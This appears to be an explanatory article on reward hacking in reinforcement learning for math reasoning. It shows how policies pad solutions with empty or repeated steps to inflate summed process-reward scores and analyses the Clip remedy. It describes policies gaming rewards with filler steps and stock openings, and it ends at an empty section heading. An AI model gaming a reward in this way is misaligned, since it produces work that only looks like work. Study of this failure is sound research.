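# Reward hacking through unnecessary steps in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, and reward clipping as a remedy

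## How step scores enter reinforcement learning for mathematics

Reward hacking through unnecessary steps is a failure that can occur when a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes solutions to problems, a scoring procedure gives them numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded text more likely. Some training schemes use a second, learned model to score each step of a solution, and reward each step according to its score. If the scheme adds up these rewards, the language model can raise its total by writing extra steps that are correct but do not help solve the problem. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented this failure in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* and proposed two remedies: capping the step scores, and replacing them with the differences between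 neighbouring scores.

Most of the experiments use two collections of problems with known answers, GSM8K and MATH. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. MATH is larger and considerably harder.

### A solution as a list of steps

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the question and the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the question together with the tokens written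 so far, the action as the next token, and the new state as the old one with that token appended. A trajectory is one complete solution written by the policy.

Researchers also divide a solution into steps. Gao and colleagues write a solution with $K$ steps as $s = (s^{(1)}, \ldots, s^{(K)})$, and its prefix through step $k$ as $p^{(k)} = (s^{(1)}, \ldots, s^{(k)})$. In one of their examples, Tom has 220 baseball cards and wants to keep at least half and share the rest equally among five brothers. In the solution, half of 220 is 110, which leaves 220 − 110 = 110 cards to share, so each brother gets 110 / 5 = 22. Here $K = 3$, and $p^{(2)}$ consists of the first two calculations.

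Software has to find where each step ends. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used the simplest rule, which ends a step at each line break. Other systems require every step to open with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, or have the policy write a special tag between steps. Language models write in many styles, so the right unit is not obvious, and some systems merge neighbouring steps before scoring them. In every case the policy writes the line breaks and markers, so it controls how many steps a solution has.

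### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

The success reward, also called a verifiable reward, depends only on the final answer:

$$\text{Correct}(q, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer of } s \text{ matches the known answer to } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It is cheap and hard to dispute. Answers in GSM8K are whole numbers, so a program only has to compare two strings.

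The success reward is limited because it arrives only once, at the end of a solution. The return from any point in a trajectory is the sum of the rewards from that point onward, so with a success reward alone, the return is the same at every step. Pan and colleagues identify this sparsity as the root of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. If an eight-step solution goes wrong at step five, the four sound steps before the error receive the same zero as the error itself. Conversely, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number receives full reward.

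Uesato and colleagues had human raters look for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were right. Among models that started from only five worked examples, those trained on the success reward made at least one wrong step in 12.4% of such solutions, compared with 5.5% for those trained on the scores of a learned reward model. These estimates are rough. The first ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 2.6% to 8.4%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to flag an error.

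Learned reward models come in two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Both are usually language models themselves, with an output between 0 and 1, and both learn from labelled examples by minimising a cross-entropy loss. For an ORM with score $r$ and label $y$, where $y = 1$ means that the final answer was right, the loss is

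$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, y \log r + (1 - y)\log(1 - r) \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training examples. A score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 if the solution was correct and about 2.30 if it was wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. The PRM loss has the same form, with one term for each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log r_k + (1 - y_k)\log(1 - r_k) \right]$$

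Here $r_k$ is the PRM's score for the prefix $p^{(k)}$ and $y_k$ is the label of step $k$.

An ORM can also produce a score partway through a solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs to make a prediction after every token, always with the correctness of the final answer as the label. The two types therefore differ more in their labels than in where the score is read. But on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though they cautioned that this might be specific to the dataset.

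### Where the step labels come from

The early PRMs relied on human labels because a program that can check a final answer cannot readily check a line of informal reasoning. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone before the correct solution was possible. They treated every step before the mistake as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. PRM800K, a public dataset from 2023, has 800,000 human labels on steps of solutions to MATH problems. Labels on that scale are expensive because the annotators need to follow the mathematics.

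Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. Their method takes a solution prefix, has a language model (the "completer") finish the solution several times, and checks the final answers. It offers two ways to turn the results into a label:

- The hard estimate is 1 if any of the continuations reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The soft estimate is the fraction of continuations that reach it.

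If one of eight continuations succeeds, the hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 0.125. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard estimates from eight continuations, mainly because hard estimates fit a standard language-modelling pipeline. They labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Gao and colleagues used the same method in 2024. They sampled 16 solutions per question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and labelled a step correct if any of eight continuations from that step succeeded.

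The hard estimate is lenient. If the completer has a 10% chance of solving the problem from a given prefix, at least one of eight independent tries will succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels of correctness, which record whether a step is right, from labels of value, which record how likely the solution is to succeed from there. Sampled continuations give labels of value, whereas a human annotator looks for correctness. A flawed step can therefore get a 1 if the completer recovers from it, and so can a step that adds nothing to a sound prefix.

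### Choosing among solutions, then training on scores

Reward models first proved useful for selecting among a policy's solutions, without changing the policy. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one that their ORM scored highest. On the full GSM8K training set, this helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. Wang and colleagues selected from 256 solutions with a PRM, ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step. On 500 MATH problems, with solutions from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, selection by the PRM reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting.

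Step scores were soon used in training as well as selection, and the two uses overlapped from the start. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one that the process reward model (PRM) scored highest, and continued from there. They then trained the policy to imitate the finished solutions. Final-answer error on GSM8K fell from 14.1% to 12.9%. In both cases, the PRM also chose among the solutions at test time. This procedure compares candidates for the same step and never adds scores together, so longer solutions have no built-in advantage.

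Wang and colleagues went further by rewarding the policy at the end of every step. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with an ORM's score at the end of each solution reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Later experience with step rewards has been more mixed. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing among solutions but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

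### The combined objective

A policy can learn from step scores and the success reward together. The objective that Gao and colleagues use, written with one term per step, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(q, p^{(k)}) + \text{Correct}(q, s) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)} \right]$$

and training tries to make it as large as possible. The average runs over questions and over the solutions that the policy writes for them. In the plainest version, $r(q, p^{(k)})$ is the PRM's raw score for step $k$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the step scores matter.

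The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model before this training. If the policy gives a solution a much higher probability than the reference model does, the logarithm is large and the objective falls. The average of this logarithm over solutions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is called a KL penalty.

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues weighted the step scores by 1, the success reward by 5 and the KL penalty by 0.1. If a solution has the right answer and three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its return without the penalty is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 5 = 7.3 from the beginning and 6.4 from the second step. The success reward adds at most 5 to any solution's return, but every step the policy writes adds another score.

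### Return and advantage in PPO and GRPO

Training algorithms decide which actions to reinforce using the advantage, which is the difference between an action's return and the average return expected at that point. The return alone is not enough, because almost any action on an easy problem leads to a high one. The two algorithms that dominate this literature differ mainly in how they estimate the average return.

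Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each point in a trajectory. If the value model predicts 5.9 at the start of the second step in the example above and the actual return is 6.4, the advantage is roughly 0.5, and PPO makes the tokens of that step more likely. In practice, PPO smooths this estimate with generalized advantage estimation, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. PPO also has its own clipping rule, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced to remove the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in a single update. This rule does not change the rewards, unlike the Clip remedy of Gao and colleagues, which changes the step scores.

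*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model, a network that is typically about as large as the policy and takes a lot of compute to run. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four solutions are right, success rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage. With a PRM, GRPO normalises all the step scores in the group together. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the current step and every later one, so the number of steps affects the advantage here too.

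### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever the reward measures. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains reward without serving the reward's intended purpose. Suppose most correct solutions in the training data of an outcome reward model (ORM) end with a line that checks the answer. The ORM may learn to give high scores to any solution with such a line, and a policy trained on those scores can then earn more reward by adding "Check: the answer is correct" to wrong solutions.

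Selection alone can expose such weaknesses. When Cobbe and colleagues let their ORM choose among more and more candidates, accuracy improved up to about 400 and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the ORM. Training applies more pressure than selection because it changes which solutions the policy writes. *VeriGate* (2026) traces the vulnerability of PRMs to imperfect training labels and to the mismatch between the text a PRM was trained on and the text it later scores. When a training scheme adds up a PRM's scores, the policy can also collect reward from filler steps, which are not wrong but do not help solve the problem.

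## Why correct but unnecessary steps raise the total reward

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step between 0 and 1, so the reward for a filler step is never negative. The policy gains more when the score is higher, and the score is often high because a filler step leaves the problem as solvable as it was before.

### What an extra step is worth

Suppose a solution has return $G$, and the policy adds $m$ filler steps with an average score of $\bar r$ without changing the final answer. Leaving out the KL penalty, the new return is

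$$G' = G + \alpha\, m\, \bar r$$

This expression has no maximum. In practice, the only limit is the length at which the training software cuts a solution off.

In one solution from Gao and colleagues' training run, the PRM gave 0.93 to a step that consisted of the word "Solve". With their weights of 1 for step scores and 5 for success, six such steps add 5.58 to the return, while a right answer adds 5. The three-step solution from the previous section had a return of 7.3 with a right answer. With a wrong answer and six of these extra steps, its return would be 2.3 + 5.58 = 7.88. Other things being equal, training would then reinforce the wrong solution more strongly than the right one.

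Unnecessary steps raise the total reward even when the PRM gives them low scores. The same solution contains a step that reads "ready", which the PRM scored at 0.12. That is very low as an estimate of whether the solution is sound so far, but it still adds to the sum, and 42 such steps add 5.04. Cross-entropy training teaches the PRM to output probabilities, not to give useless steps a score of zero, and the objective then uses each probability as a reward. Gao and colleagues' Clip remedy changes this by subtracting a threshold from each score.

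When the policy could end its solution, it can raise its total reward by adding a filler step instead, which earns a small positive score and lets it add another. The success reward does not favour stopping, since it is the same either way if the answer does not change. The value model in PPO does not correct the problem, because it learns to predict the high returns of padded solutions as they become common. A solution that stops promptly then returns less than predicted and gets a negative advantage.

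The KL penalty partly discourages unnecessary steps. With a weight of 0.1, it cancels the reward for a step scored 0.93 only if the policy is about 11,000 times as likely as the reference model to write that step (a log ratio of 9.3). For a step scored 0.12, being about 3.3 times as likely is enough, so the penalty discourages low-scored filler more effectively than high-scored filler. The penalty probably also weakens as a solution becomes repetitive, because language models, including the reference model, tend to continue repetition. Pan and colleagues conclude in their survey that a KL penalty alone does not fully prevent reward hacking, and Gao and colleagues used one throughout.

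This effect depends on adding the step scores as much as on the scores themselves. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used a PRM to choose among finished solutions and multiplied each solution's step scores together. Six extra steps that each score 0.93 would multiply a solution's score by about 0.65, so padding makes the solution less likely to be chosen. A PRM can therefore work well for choosing among finished solutions and still give bad rewards if a training scheme adds its scores.

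### Why filler gets a good score

Most of the PRMs in this literature are trained on labels from sampled continuations. A completer model tries to finish the solution from each step, and under hard estimation the step gets a positive label if any try reaches the right answer. If each try succeeds with probability $v$, eight tries give a positive label with probability $1 - (1 - v)^8$, which is 90% at $v = 0.25$ and 99.6% at $v = 0.5$. A line that restates the question or repeats an earlier result hardly changes $v$, so it gets a positive label about as often as the useful step before it. Once the solution contains the right answer, $v$ is close to 1 and nearly any harmless line gets a positive label. The reward for a step should depend on what the step changed, but these labels measure the state of the solution after it.

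Human labels also leave open whether a PRM should reward unnecessary steps. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a step positive, negative or neutral, and neutral could cover a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. They included the neutral label to put off the decision about ambiguous steps, which a user of the data can later count as positive or negative. Counting neutral steps as positive trains the PRM to reward filler.

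*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how PRMs score such steps. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular kinds of flaw. For the redundancy test, GPT-4o inserted steps that a reader could delete without harming the solution. This produced 758 solutions averaging 15.3 steps, about two of them redundant. They then counted how often each PRM rejected the redundant steps and how often it accepted the sound ones. The table converts both counts into rejection rates.

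| PRM | Redundant steps rejected | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 open PRMs | 17.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 6.0% |

On average, the PRMs rejected redundant steps only slightly more often than sound ones. Math-Shepherd, the PRM of Wang and colleagues, rejected far more redundant steps than most, but it rejected sound steps just as often, so its scores did not distinguish between the two. ReasonEval-7B did noticeably better but still accepted three quarters of the redundant steps. On a combined measure of accuracy for this test, the open PRMs averaged 50.5, close to the 50 that random guessing scores on the benchmark as a whole, while human volunteers scored 80.2 on a sample of the problems.

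Not all of this is a defect, because most of these PRMs learned to detect mistakes, and a redundant step is not a mistake. The problem arises when a training scheme uses their scores to measure usefulness. Better labels may make the scores reflect usefulness more closely. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaced continuation-test labels with labels that favour steps moving a model towards the known answer, and the resulting PRM scored 21.87% higher on the benchmark of Song and colleagues. But the largest gains came in the tests of soundness, so the overall figure is a poor measure of how much better the new PRM detects redundant steps.

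### What happened in training

Gao and colleagues tested the raw step scores on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. They trained it with PPO for up to five epochs (passes through the training questions) and measured its accuracy on the MATH test set. One run used the success reward alone, a second added an ORM's score at the end of each solution, and a third added the PRM's score at every step. Both reward models started from the same model as the policy.

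They measured both greedy accuracy, where the policy always takes the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy, where it draws each token at random according to its probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success reward and ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success reward and raw PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |

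The success reward alone raised greedy accuracy by almost six points. Adding the ORM did not notably change accuracy or solution length. Gao and colleagues suggest that an estimate of correctness adds little when training already has access to correctness itself. An ORM also gives only one reward per solution, so extra steps earn no extra reward.

Adding the PRM's scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half that of the untrained model. The table gives the result after one epoch because performance degraded badly in later ones. The policy still received 5 for each right answer, but the PRM's scores outweighed that reward. Solutions also grew much longer and the number of steps rose sharply, which did not happen in the other two runs.

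Greedy accuracy also fell below sampled accuracy, though it was higher in the other three rows. This may be because padding had become the policy's most probable output, so random sampling sometimes avoided it. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this.

Their case study shows what the solutions had become. The question asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy's solution opens with five short steps:

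- "Understand pattern", scored 0.98
- "Find known numbers", scored 0.97
- "Establish formula", scored 0.96
- "Plug numbers into formula", scored 0.94
- "Solve", scored 0.93

These steps contain no mathematics, only headings for work that the policy never does, yet together they earn 4.78, almost as much as a right answer. Later steps shrink to single words and an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution has a return of 146.42. No step can earn more than 1, so even if the final answer had been right, the solution would have needed at least 142 steps to reach that total.

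The falling scores suggest that the PRM could partly distinguish an empty heading from nonsense, but any step that scores above zero still raises the sum. The PRM had learned from ordinary solutions by a similar model, which would rarely contain a step like "nothing", so it was extrapolating when it scored such steps.

### Why accuracy fell

Padding raises the reward, which explains why the policy padded its solutions but not why it stopped solving problems, since a right answer with padding earns the most. For the three-step solution above, a right answer with six filler steps returns 12.88, more than either alternative.

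The relative size of the rewards may be part of the explanation. In a solution with a total reward of 146.42, the success reward makes up at most about 3%, and variation in the number of steps can easily hide it. A long solution may also reach the length limit before it states an answer. Both explanations fit the results, but Gao and colleagues did not test them separately.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports a related failure in experiments with Google's Gemma models and describes it as a trap in the learning process. In one variant, the reward for each step was the chance that another language model, called the prover, would solve the problem from there. This is the quantity $v$ from the continuation test. A strong prover can often solve the problem whether or not the policy has just restated the question, so restating it earns a high reward.

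The policy learned to open its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Setlur and colleagues saw similar behaviour across several training runs. They point out that correct solutions would have earned more reward, but that the policy settled for the easier reward and did not recover. In one of their samples, the problem is to count the ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 members. The policy restates the problem and writes the right formula, but answers 104,005 instead of 12,650.

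Gao and colleagues' policy ended its solutions with a long run of steps that contained less and less, while Setlur and colleagues' policy wrote a stock opening. In both cases, the reward measured how promising the solution looked after a step, so the step got credit for promise that was already there. Setlur and colleagues then rewarded the change in the chance of success instead, so a step that only restates the question earns roughly nothing.

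The same exploit occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a language model to judge other models' answers, with a reward for writing critiques that resemble human ones. When the reward measured the share of human critiques the model covered, the model wrote an excessive number of critiques. The researchers then switched to a measure that also takes irrelevant critiques into account, but late in training the model began to repeat the same critique. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

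### Three padded solutions

A training run mixes many causes, so Gao and colleagues also built padded solutions by hand and compared their returns with that of the original. Their published example uses the problem about Tom's 220 baseball cards, which a three-step solution answers correctly with 110, the number of cards Tom keeps. They padded it in three ways:

- **Nonsense steps at the end.** After the third step come lines such as "Step done", "Step end" and "Step show".
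- **A repeated middle step.** The second step, which works out how many cards are left to share, appears several times in a row before the solution moves on.
- **A repeated last sentence.** The solution runs to its end and then states "The answer is: 110" over and over.

Every version contains the same mathematics, so a difference in return reflects the padding, not the quality of the reasoning. A sound reward would rank the original at least as high as the padded versions. Under the raw PRM scores, solutions padded with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step received far higher returns than the originals, and the gap grew with the amount of padding. This confirms the mechanism without any training, since padding alone raises the return and a policy only has to learn to produce it.

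Repeating the last sentence was the most useful kind of padding for testing other defences. With enough repetitions, the padded solution scored higher than the original even when Gao and colleagues applied a length penalty or divided the scores by the number of steps. They also tested Clip and their other remedy, Delta, which takes differences between neighbouring scores, on all three kinds of padding.

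The test is limited because a person designed these solutions to be pointless, and a policy under training may learn to add padding that is harder to recognise. *ScalePRM* (2025), for instance, reports policies that split simple operations into many small steps, each of which makes some progress towards the solution.

### Repetition, empty steps and useful checks

Repeated steps, empty steps, and checks of earlier work are different, though descriptions of this exploit often call everything in a padded solution "repetition". A check can be useful even when it looks like padding.

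The first calculation of Tom's remaining cards moves the solution forward, but an identical second copy does not. Scoring each step in isolation cannot distinguish the two, because they differ only in what came before. A PRM receives the whole prefix as input, and some PRMs do a little better with repetition. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 3.5% of the redundant steps in Song and colleagues' benchmark, but 16.3% of the faulty steps in solutions that loop back to an earlier point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often "farm" step rewards by repeating early steps that are known to earn partial credit.

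Empty steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Step nothing" contain no result that a later step could use, and software that searched for duplicated lines would miss them if the policy varied the wording.

Steps that check earlier work are harder to classify as necessary or unnecessary. A solution may substitute its answer back into the question, or compute a total by a second method. These steps revisit earlier work and often produce a number the solution already contains. Setlur and colleagues argue that a language model may even need trivial or repetitive steps to reach a correct answer, so they reject mathematical relevance as the main standard for rewarding a step.

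The value of checking shows up only across many solutions. Suppose 20% of a policy's draft solutions contain an error, and a check finds and repairs half of these errors. Checking then raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, but in nine solutions out of ten it changes nothing, either because there was no error or because the check missed it. In those nine, the chance of success is about the same before and after the check, as it is for a filler step. Under a reward based on a single solution, most checks will therefore tend to score like padding, and a fixed penalty for each step will discourage checking altogether. The success reward can still support checking, because checking leads to more correct answers.

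A solution with more steps is not necessarily padded. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy that had received a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 GSM8K test problems, it wrote an average of 6.13 lines. Correct solutions had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Simple padding would produce the opposite pattern, although the audit could not rule out subtler kinds. Unlike a sum of PRM scores, the bonus was given only once, at the third line, and further lines did not increase it.

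Some later designs are meant to allow useful repetition. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a looping solution loses 0.3 only if it fails to reach the exact answer, so a policy can go back over its work without penalty as long as it gets there. *ATTNPO* (2026) measures how much attention the final solution gives to each earlier step, where attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on previous text. Steps that receive little attention count as redundant, and in solutions with a positive advantage, the method reinforces them less and leaves the essential steps alone. Attention is an indirect measure of whether a step is useful, and a check that merely confirms a result might receive little of it. But if the method misjudges a useful step, reinforcing it less does less harm than penalizing it.

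## Capping each step's reward

Raw scores from a process reward model (PRM) pay for filler because every score is above zero. The Clip remedy of Gao and colleagues shifts the scores so that the most a step can earn is nothing. For a threshold $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the reward for step $k$ is

$$r(q, p^{(k)}) = \min\left(r_{\text{process}}(q, p^{(k)}) - \eta,\; 0\right)$$

where $r_{\text{process}}$ is the PRM's raw score. A step that scores $\eta$ or more gets zero, and a step that scores less gets a negative reward equal to its shortfall. If $\eta = 0.7$, a score of 0.93 becomes 0 and a score of 0.12 becomes −0.58. The success reward does not change, so a right answer is now the only thing that earns anything. Gao and colleagues expected that under a suitable $\eta$ most steps would get zero, and that training could then concentrate on reducing errors.

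### Why Clip needs both the cap and the subtraction

The formula is the same as capping each score at $\eta$ and then subtracting $\eta$. Pan and colleagues leave out the subtraction in their survey, describing Clip only as a cap on the process reward at a threshold.

A cap alone would leave the exploit in place. It slightly reduces the reward for each filler step, but a model can still raise its total without limit by adding more of them. With a cap of 0.7 and no subtraction, a filler step scored 0.93 still earns 0.7, so eight of them earn 5.6, more than the 5 that Gao and colleagues give for a right answer. Without the cap, six steps were enough.

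Subtraction alone also fails, but only when filler steps have high scores. A step scored 0.93 would receive 0.23 after the subtraction, and 22 such steps would receive 5.06. Gao and colleagues tested a similar method, a length penalty that applies to each step but doesn't cap its reward. Solutions they padded with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step still received high returns.

In the padded solution from their training run, the five opening headings scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and three of the later filler steps scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The table gives the total reward for these eight steps under each rule, with an illustrative threshold of 0.7, and the total after ten more filler steps are added. The totals leave out the success reward and the KL penalty.

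| Reward for each step | The eight steps | With ten more scored 0.12 | With ten more scored 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 5.23 | 6.43 | 14.53 |
| Cap at 0.7, no subtraction | 3.95 | 5.15 | 10.95 |
| Subtract 0.7, no cap | −0.37 | −6.17 | 1.93 |
| Clip | −1.65 | −7.45 | −1.65 |

Only Clip prevents both kinds of extra step from raising the total. The five headings contribute 0, and the three later steps contribute −0.50, −0.58 and −0.57. Adding ten more steps scored 0.12 lowers the total by another 5.8, while adding ten scored 0.93 leaves it unchanged.

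### What Clip guarantees

Since no single reward is above zero, the step rewards of any trajectory add up to at most zero:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\left(r_{\text{process}}(q, p^{(k)}) - \eta,\; 0\right) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } K$$

With Gao and colleagues' weights, and ignoring the KL penalty, the return is therefore at most 5 for a solution with a right answer and at most 0 for one with a wrong answer. This reverses the ranking in the earlier example, where the raw scores gave the padded wrong solution 7.88 and the plain right one 7.3. Under Clip with $\eta = 0.7$, each solution loses 0.1 for a step scored 0.6, so the return is 4.9 for the right solution and −0.1 for the padded wrong one.

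Clip's main strength is that the bound holds whatever scores the PRM assigns, even if the PRM fails to detect filler or the policy finds text that the PRM overrates.

Clip sets no matching lower bound. A step can lose up to $\eta$, so a solution with $K$ steps can lose up to $\eta K$. At a threshold of 0.7, nine steps scored 0.1 would lose a total of 5.4, which more than cancels the reward for a right answer. This would happen to a correct solution only if the PRM scored its steps far too low, but Clip does not rule it out.

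Clip also does not always penalise padding. A filler step scored above $\eta$ gets a reward of zero. The headings in the padded solution all scored above 0.9, so the step rewards would give a policy that already wrote them no incentive to stop. When Gao and colleagues applied Clip to their hand-made padded solutions, the returns fell further as the repetition grew, so at least some of that padding must have scored below their threshold, but a policy under training could settle on filler that scores above it.

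An extra step can still help slightly if it raises the scores of later steps, because each PRM score depends on the whole prefix. Suppose a reassuring but empty sentence lifts the next step's score from 0.50 to 0.65. At a threshold of 0.7, the penalty for that step shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. The policy gains 0.15, but it can never gain more than the penalties it would otherwise have incurred. This follows from the formula, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

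### Pressure towards short and merged solutions

If no step can earn a positive reward, the model never loses a step reward by leaving one out. This feature of the formula and related work suggest that Clip could favour solutions that are too short. Gao and colleagues do not report such a problem, and training with Clip stayed stable in their tests.

If a policy makes a mistake in a long solution and the PRM scores each step by whether the solution can still succeed, the steps after the mistake will also score low, and Clip will penalize each of them. Suppose the policy needs three more steps, each scored 0.2, to find and correct the mistake. At a threshold of 0.7, those steps reduce the total reward by 1.5. If a correct answer adds 5, continuing increases the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 30%. Below that, the policy gets a higher expected reward by stating a wrong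 answer immediately.

Both sides of this problem appeared earlier in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, rewards actions that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. When every reward is positive, an agent can collect more reward by going in circles. In the paper's example, an expert reaches the goal in two moves, but an agent that doubles back once before finishing collects more reward, even though the backward move earns almost nothing. When rewards are mostly negative, agents often end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

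*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive and negative rewards on simple simulated tasks. With positive rewards, the agents always ran to the time limit and never learned the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could also end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate. Solving a math problem is closer to this last case, since the policy can write down any answer and stop. But the agents in these experiments had no separate reward for success, whereas Gao and colleagues' policy gets a reward of 5 for a right answer, which should offset much of the pressure to give up.

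Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same tension in language models trained with GRPO. In *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, they call it a "cumulative trap": summing step signals leads either to longer solutions or to exploration that stops too soon, depending on the sign of the signals. They divide the sum by length, so that the objective measures average value instead of total value.

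The policy can also reduce its penalties by merging steps, because it decides where each step ends. Suppose three consecutive steps score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.7, their penalties add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5. If the policy writes the same text as one step, the PRM gives only the last score, 0.9, and the penalty disappears. At the extreme, the policy would write its whole solution as one step, and the PRM would act as an outcome reward model.

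*Stop Summation* (2025) reports this outcome, though from a different cause. The training scheme subtracted a baseline from the process reward at every step, so of two solutions with equal total reward, the one with more steps lost more. The policy eventually learned to put everything into one very long step. Clip penalizes only steps that score below $\eta$, so its pressure toward fewer steps should be weaker.

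### Baselines can move the zero point

Clip works because an extra step that avoids a penalty adds exactly zero reward. Under PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, a step that earns nothing and changes nothing leaves the return the same. Ideally, the value model's prediction also stays the same, so the step gains no advantage. Some other training algorithms subtract an average from the rewards before using them, which can make such a step advantageous again.

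GRPO differs because it normalises the step rewards within each group. Suppose the eight Clip rewards in the table were the only step rewards in a group. Their average is about −0.21 and their standard deviation about 0.27, so normalisation turns a reward of 0 into about +0.77, and every unnecessary heading again adds to the sum. This calculation is an inference from the two formulas, since Gao and colleagues did not combine Clip with this kind of normalisation. They did normalise the unclipped scores, and training became unstable.

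The condition that matters is therefore whether an extra step is worth more than zero after every subtraction, and *Cliff* (2026) works it out for another training scheme. In that scheme, a judge finds the first mistake in a wrong solution, and the text before it can receive partial credit. Each token there gets a credit of $\lambda A_{\text{cor}}$, where $A_{\text{cor}}$ is the credit for a token in a correct solution and $\lambda$ is a fraction, minus a baseline $b$. Making the valid part longer cannot raise a wrong solution's total if

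$$\lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b \le 0$$

The baseline was typically about 0.05, which would have required a very small $\lambda$, so the main experiments set it to zero.

But *Cliff* also argues that meeting this condition is not essential. If the added text is genuine reasoning that takes the solution further before it goes wrong, a training scheme should reward it. The same objection applies to Clip. A crucial step scored 0.98 and an empty heading scored 0.93 both get zero, so Clip loses the differences in PRM score between good steps and only penalizes bad ones.

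### Choosing the threshold

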